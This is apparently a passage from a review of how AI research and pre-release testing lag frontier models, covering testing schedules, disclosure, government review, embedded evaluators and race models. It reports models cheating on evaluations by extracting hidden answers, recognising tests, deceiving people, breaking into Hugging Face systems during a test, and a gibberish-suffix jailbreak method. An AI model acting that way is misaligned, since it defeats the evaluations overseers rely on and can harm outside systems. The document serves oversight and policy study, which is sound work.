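The figure for the dated papers is close to the one that assumes a full year between test and publication. Many researchers may have tested something near the best available model and then taken about a year to publish the results. However, the dated papers are not a typical sample. Among papers with full text, 28 percent in medicine gave a date, compared with only 5 percent in coding. Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that their comparisons cannot isolate the effect of peer review.

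Part of the gap comes from the choice of model rather than from delay. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a weaker model when the same company already offered a stronger one from the same family and of about the same age. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Most of these cases pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day puts many of those pairs outside the audit's 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

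Price is an obvious reason to pick the weaker model, since GPT-3.5 was free in ChatGPT and GPT-4 cost money. Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure researchers' reasons, so it is unknown how many chose it because of cost. Studying the cheaper model may also be the right choice if most people use it.

Readers can easily miss all this because, by the audit's estimate, 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, when the researchers had tested particular models with particular settings. A doctor who reads in 2026 that AI fails at a diagnosis may be reading about a model from 2024. The audit does not show that a newer model would have passed, because nobody repeated the experiments.

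### One trial from start to finish

One well-documented study shows how the time adds up. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models, with some of the companies' safety filters switched off, while the other half could use only the internet.

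Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual steps, most clearly in growing cells. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a beginner with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a beginner without one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

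| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The first of 39 sessions takes place |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and participants get it for the last 12 sessions |
| 18 August | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions |
| 22 August | The last session takes place |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro takes the lead on the ECI |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro takes the lead |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro takes the lead |
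| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex takes the lead |
| 18 February 2026 | **The paper appears** |

The paper appeared 180 days after the last session, and four new models took the lead in that time. That pace was not unusual. The Decoder reports that models hold the lead for a median of seven weeks, which would mean three or four changes in 180 days.

The team started with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and added new ones as they were released, so by the last session participants were using the highest-scoring model in the world. Even so, the study described superseded models by the time it was made public. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

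The result still gives later trials a baseline. It also showed that models which do very well on written biology tests may help a beginner with lab work much less than their scores suggest. This may well hold for later models, although a more capable one could prove it wrong.

The trial was also only partly separate from the industry. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it with funding partly from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

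### What slows research down

People often blame peer review for the delay. Maganur and Kejriwal write that journals can publish a paper months or even years after its preprint. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of *NEJM AI*, a medical journal whose first issue, in January 2024, contained manuscripts submitted in early 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4.

But Hong and colleagues released their paper as a preprint, so journal review accounts for none of their 180 days. The team kept its analysts from knowing who had used the language models, and it registered its statistical plan before revealing this to them. It could have published sooner without such precautions, but fewer people would have trusted the result.

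Computing costs burden some kinds of research more than others. Maganur and Kejriwal describe concern about a "compute divide" that could marginalize universities in AI research. Universities can't afford to train a frontier model. Testing a finished one costs far less, but a long series of tests on the most expensive version can still exceed a small grant. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to cover testing costs explicitly, and fear that otherwise only a few rich groups with close ties to industry will be able to test the best models properly. In the biology trial, computing probably cost little compared with the laboratory and eight weeks of wages for 153 people.

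Some safety research requires access that outside researchers can't get even with funding. More than a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers analysed the internal workings of models. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, so they cannot check whether their findings hold for a closed model such as GPT-5. Researchers who study harm to users need records of real conversations, but Strauss and colleagues note that independent researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and limited collections of old chat logs.

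Companies are more clearly responsible for this obstacle than for any of the others. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics limited samples of their logs and accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for those who share data. They argue that most of the software needed already exists, which would make the barrier more legal and commercial than technical.

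Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, however. Silva and Oduro found that 4.8 percent of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems, six times the share among safety papers. Ethics researchers generally have no special access to company data, but they often choose questions they can answer by testing a product from outside or talking to the people it affects. Safety researchers could do more of this.

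Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that companies also influence which questions academics ask. Industry has the money, the computers and the ability to hire away talent, and academics end up testing or improving whatever the companies make. They call this "academic research capture". It would help explain why university researchers wrote so little about addiction. But Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, and another cause on the list explains the gap equally well without corporate influence. A researcher under pressure to publish will prefer to study a harm that shows up in a single answer, such as an insult, over one that develops over months of conversation.

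Market incentives therefore account for only part of the delay. Competition can also change how much a given delay matters. Six months between experiment and paper mattered less when GPT-4 led for almost a year than when four models took the lead in six months.

### Where universities went first

Universities were ahead in some areas. Strauss and colleagues write that academics often establish the basic ideas that corporate labs then apply and refine. One of their examples, the transformer, is a poor one because Google researchers introduced that design in 2017, but there are better examples in safety research.

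In July 2023 a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University published an automatic way of breaking chatbots' safeguards. Its program searched for a string of characters, mostly gibberish, that would make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. The team ran the search on open-weight models, whose internals it could inspect, and some of the strings also worked on closed products, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The companies could block the published strings, but the method could generate more.

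In May 2023, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on human preferences. Under the standard approach, developers first trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to steer the chatbot towards answers that this model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation does without the separate model. It adjusts the chatbot directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the chatbot can drift from where it started. Meta used the method for its Llama 3 models, which it began to release in April 2024.

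The method in this second case counts as alignment research, and companies plainly found it useful. But it also made chatbots simpler and cheaper to train, so it may have helped companies release models faster as well as more safely.

Outsiders have also found faults that the companies' own safety training left in place. Silva and Oduro cite a 2024 study of racism in language models by Hofmann and colleagues, who worked at universities and a non-profit institute. The team gave models similar texts in African American English and standard American English, and compared what the models inferred about the speakers. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had reduced openly racist answers about Black people but not this hidden bias, so a developer who checked only for open racism could have concluded that the training had worked.

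These teams didn't need a company's usage logs because they worked with open-weight models, public products or a mathematical idea. In those conditions, a university can move as fast as a company or faster. A study of how months of conversation with a chatbot affect its users would need those logs.

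## How long models are tested before release and what is disclosed

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but sometimes less than a week with later models, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

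In July 2024, The Washington Post cited unnamed people who said OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Complaints about short testing times continued into 2026. In July, some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios does not name the testers or the companies whose models they tested.

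The non-profit METR, which reports under its own name, received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. METR said it tested o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. TechCrunch later clarified that METR did not mean it had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

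| Models | Reported time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | Anonymous sources, relayed by City AM; OpenAI gives the same figure for its safety work |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About a week | Anonymous sources, in the Washington Post |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week, with an early version | A named evaluator, METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | "Relatively short" | A named evaluator, METR, quoted by TechCrunch |
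| OpenAI's new models (as of April 2025) | Days, sometimes less than a week | Anonymous sources, relayed by City AM |
| Frontier models (as of July 2026) | Days instead of weeks in some cases | Anonymous testers, in Axios |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI described its six months with GPT-4 as time spent making the model safer, which includes fixing problems as well as finding them. Most of the later figures describe how long particular testers had. A company could test a model for two months and give outside testers access for only the last week. OpenAI's schedules very likely got shorter, but comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change.

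Six months of testing would also be hard to fit into current release schedules. One tracker put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in the first months of 2026, according to R&D World (2026). At that pace, a company that tested every model for six months would have three or four in testing at once, and each would reach customers well after its rivals' newer models. That gives companies a commercial reason to shorten testing, but a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did.

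The public gets independent results much sooner when evaluators have early access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers. METR published its findings on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the day each model came out. For DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which it evaluated without the developer, it published about seven weeks and six weeks after release, respectively. But partnership doesn't guarantee early results. METR's report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model.

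### What testers need time for

Much of a tester's time goes into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers try different instructions, tools and supporting software, because a model that fails a task with one set-up may succeed with another. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones, and warned that better set-ups might exist. The developers had no part in that work, so they can't have imposed the limit, and evaluators are presumably short of staff as well as access.

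Testers also need time to interpret their results. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

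Harder tests take time and money to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a cybersecurity test in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A team that started work when it received a model could not finish such a test within a week.

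One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. If that is right, a one-week test would miss such abilities unless testers now know where to look.

The number of days between access and release overstates the time that testers can use. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, Axios reports, and the developer limits how much they can send through it. Suppose a team wants to run 100 tasks six times each, and every run uses 8 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). That is the budget METR set for each DeepSeek-R1 run, while the other numbers here are invented:

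600 runs × 8 million tokens = 4.8 billion tokens

With a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, the work takes three days and eight hours. If four teams share that limit equally, each needs more than 13 days, so a team with one week finishes only about half of its runs. The developer could raise the limit without delaying its launch, but it would have to divert computing power from other uses. A low limit is therefore better evidence that the developer is saving computing power, or gives outside testing low priority, than that it is rushing the release.

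### Can automated tests make up for less time?

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models. This is a reasonable answer for some kinds of tests, because a program can ask a model thousands of fixed questions overnight, check whether the code the model writes works, and count how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

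One model can also check another's work. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which people would have needed far longer to read. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Automation can do little to speed up tests that depend on people. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and automated marking would not have made their cells grow faster. Experts can use automated tools to search for new ways around a model's safeguards, but they still have to judge whether what they find would help someone do real harm.

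Some OpenAI researchers complained that, under the faster process, the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons, City AM reports. Testing a nearly finished model also misses any changes in behaviour caused by later training.

Automated results are also becoming harder to trust. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, repeating the test will not reveal the problem.

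Automation could explain part of the shorter schedule, but OpenAI could have used the time it saved for more tests. By these accounts, it released its models sooner instead. Competition is a plausible reason, though none of the published accounts includes an internal document confirming it.

### Who controls access

Outside testing of closed models in the United States is mostly voluntary. Companies decide who can test their models, for how long and on what terms. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. He thinks short testing times and limited access both result from this dependence.

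METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such terms. It signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be a check for trade secrets and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

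Longer testing just before release would not address risks that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a safety test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to do this earlier work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

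Earlier testing worked in at least one case. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people at a high rate and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. A tester who first saw the model in the week before release could have given the same warning, but Anthropic would have had to delay the launch to act on it.

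### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

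Part of the drop in the average score in 2025 comes from changes to the index, which added new questions and covered Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32) and xAI (14) for the first time. Without those three companies, the 2025 average would be about 46, still well below the previous average of 58. The new questions may account for some of the remaining difference.

IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to score higher, perhaps because corporate customers ask for documentation. These companies may also have fewer secrets to protect, since neither IBM nor Writer has led the capability rankings.

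Few developers publish safety results that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI looked for seven well-known models' results on common benchmarks for safety, fairness and accuracy, and most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of these benchmarks, though nearly all the developers reported results on the usual tests of ability. Stanford HAI notes that companies also run their own safety tests but rarely disclose them in a comparable form. The missing results therefore do not show that the models went untested.

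The system cards that describe these internal tests have sometimes come late. Three cases from 2025 drew particular criticism.

| Model | Release | First published safety results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | A short model card on 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | Results on a web page on 14 May, with no system card | 30 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | A model card dated 20 August | 42 days |

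Google justified its limited initial disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the model was still experimental, although it had opened the model to all users of its chatbot within days of release. It published a fuller technical report in June. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. It later posted the model's results on a new web page, where it promised to post safety scores more regularly. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI over Grok 4 before xAI published the model's card.

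All three companies later disclosed more promptly. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in November Google and xAI published cards on the day they released Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Competition had not eased by then, so it cannot have made prompt disclosure impossible. The earlier delays suggest that the companies gave documentation a lower priority than the launch date. They are weaker evidence that testing was also late, because the companies may have finished the tests on time.

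### Government access before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that could give the US government up to 30 days to test some models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, says developers may give the government access before they release a model to "other trusted partners". Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

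The order covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order would not cover a chatbot that fostered emotional dependence but lacked advanced cyber abilities.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that at least some companies see extra days of testing as a disadvantage. With a median of 49 days between releases, a 90-day review would still be running when the company's next model was ready. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of that interval, though the company can train its next model in the meantime.

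Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It excludes open-weight models and limits the access that the developer's employees have to a model during the review, people briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing this late lets the government review almost the same product that customers will get, but it leaves the company little time to fix any problems.

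Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The tests are also classified, so the public can't check whether a developer has used the full 30 days. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes.

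The civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, has published less than it used to. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. The centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

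A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model before release, and the agency could extend this by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The bill went to two House committees.

### Binding duties in Europe and US states

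Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. Many leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they normally send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale.

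California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. Publishing a model card six weeks after release, as happened with Grok 4, would now probably break that law. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

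Neither the EU's act nor California's law sets a minimum number of testing days. A company could comply after a short test if it did the required assessments and described them honestly. These laws do more to prevent late or missing documents than to lengthen testing.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, amid calls to slow down, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious pledge to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this access would cover training, testing and deployment. Evaluators could then start months before release and follow the model as it changed. Apollo warns that the plan may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

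Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

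OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said they met its commitments under a voluntary White House accord from late September.

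OpenAI had already fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. If staff fear losing their jobs for talking to evaluators, the evaluators' formal access will be less useful.

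In early December, the companies had yet to do much of what they promised in the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have independent board committees meet by the same date to review their compliance.

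## Economic models of firms that trade safety for speed

One would expect short tests and late system cards from companies in a race, but also from companies that put little value on testing. Economists use race models to work out when rivalry alone would make a firm take risks it would otherwise avoid. In these models, each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

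### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI, and a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

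A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − lead, where s is now the leader's safety level and the lead is the difference in capability. Its choice is between two payoffs:

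let the leader win: s × (1 − e)

overtake the leader: just under s − lead

Overtaking does not pay as long as s is no greater than lead ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so:

leader's safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.1. The chance of disaster would then be just over 90 percent, but the follower would still prefer that to losing, which would get it nothing. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

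Rivalry causes all the danger in this model, because a team with no rival would choose full safety. But the rivalry need not be commercial. A team may mind losing because the winner would take its customers or because it distrusts the winner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should assume the people in this race believe the winner will decide humanity's fate. The formula gives the same result whether a team is greedy or frightened, so we can't use it to determine whether market incentives are to blame.

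### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum equally likely. A higher maximum reduces the danger because skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
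|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In their model, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a team that knows everyone's takes risks if a rival is close behind. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and low values for maximum capability and enmity (both 0.5), the chance of disaster is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

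Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the danger is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Public benchmarks let AI companies compare their released models, so their situation is closer to the last row of the table than the first. Epoch AI's scores also show rivals trailing the leader by a fraction of a point, and narrow leads make this race dangerous. But nobody can convert index points into the economic model's units, so the formula can't be used to calculate how dangerous the actual leads are.

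### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm has limited money to spend on speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and on safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

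If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. One explanation is that a firm's safety work does little good if a rival finishes first, which becomes more likely with each additional rival. This shift speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected payoff is negative:

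0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

A firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still bears the risk and has an expected payoff of −9. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 7 − 9 = −5.5. Joining is therefore better, as long as it doesn't raise the risk by much. In an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

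This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that would bind everyone. But an executive who expects AGI to be hugely profitable and somewhat dangerous could behave the same way.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Firms with few rivals expect to gain from AGI, so they presumably have more reason to make it safe. Above the critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though she accepts that competition often benefits consumers. If a market has only two or three developers, a government that restricts their chip supply could make AGI riskier.

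### When safety research has its own pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the formal model closest to the claim that companies have outrun safety research. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety represents things like the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control.

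There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Once the leader's capability exceeds it, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as the leader's capability moves further above the safety level. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

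Racing means that both firms develop at full speed forever. Pacing, in the simplest case, means that both keep level with safety. Suppose the hazard is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is ahead of safety. For two equally capable firms that start level with safety, the value of each path, relative to current profit, is:

pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms do better by slowing down together than by racing when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps gaining on it. Slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possible values of λ into three ranges.

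| Hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and no equilibrium keeps them level with safety |
| Between the two cutoffs | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard would sustain pacing. When safety research is faster, firms therefore gain less from outrunning it, in addition to the direct effect of closing the gap. When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant hazard, and the same cutoffs apply.

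Competition traps the firms only in the middle range, where both would earn more by pacing but each races if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up and then resume racing, but this would be worth 0.3396 to the firm, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to rule out the slowdown. The firms could avoid this by agreeing to pace, with the threat that both would race forever if either broke the agreement.

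When the hazard, λ, is low, an agreement to keep pace with safety research would reduce both firms' profits. They move ahead of safety research because they think growth is worth the risk, not because a rival forces them to. Firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so λ doesn't include harm to the public that leaves the companies in business.

Two further results make a slowdown look less likely. If safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. When the hazard grows with the gap, impatient firms are more likely to race. A company that needs cash soon to pay for chips it has already ordered is presumably impatient.

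### Secrecy and trust

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models private before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could help by letting a firm's rivals know that it is keeping its word.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes it easier for firms to hold back. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch and respond to each other over time, so a firm that sees its rival holding back has a reason to do the same. Their model is more realistic because AI companies release several models a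 year and follow each other's work closely.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), making a shared catastrophe worse does not deter companies from deploying, because the catastrophe affects every rival's payoff alike and so cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader lowers the hazard directly by slowing down. Whether a larger shared risk encourages restraint therefore depends largely on whether a company believes its own restraint would make the world safer, or that someone else would cause the same disaster a little later.

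The most doubtful assumption in their model is that safety research moves at a fixed speed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out the argument that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers need powerful models to study, and such models may also do some of the research. If so, pausing development would also slow safety research, and companies would gain less by waiting. But companies can pay for more safety research, which would raise g without a pause.

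### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a race between three labs that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs finish in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that made every lab devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, with that share set to maximise their joint payoff.

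The racing labs speed up for two reasons. Each lab is more likely to win the commercial prize if it arrives early. Each lab also counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, even though a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

| Condition | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 | 75% |
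| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither force (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the second row. Either force alone produces a much weaker race than the two together, because each strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates has more reason to compete for the prize.

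It is hard to separate the contest's contribution to the risk from that of the shared hazard, because the split depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the shared hazard first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan sets the racing labs' chance of catastrophe at 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the main cause.

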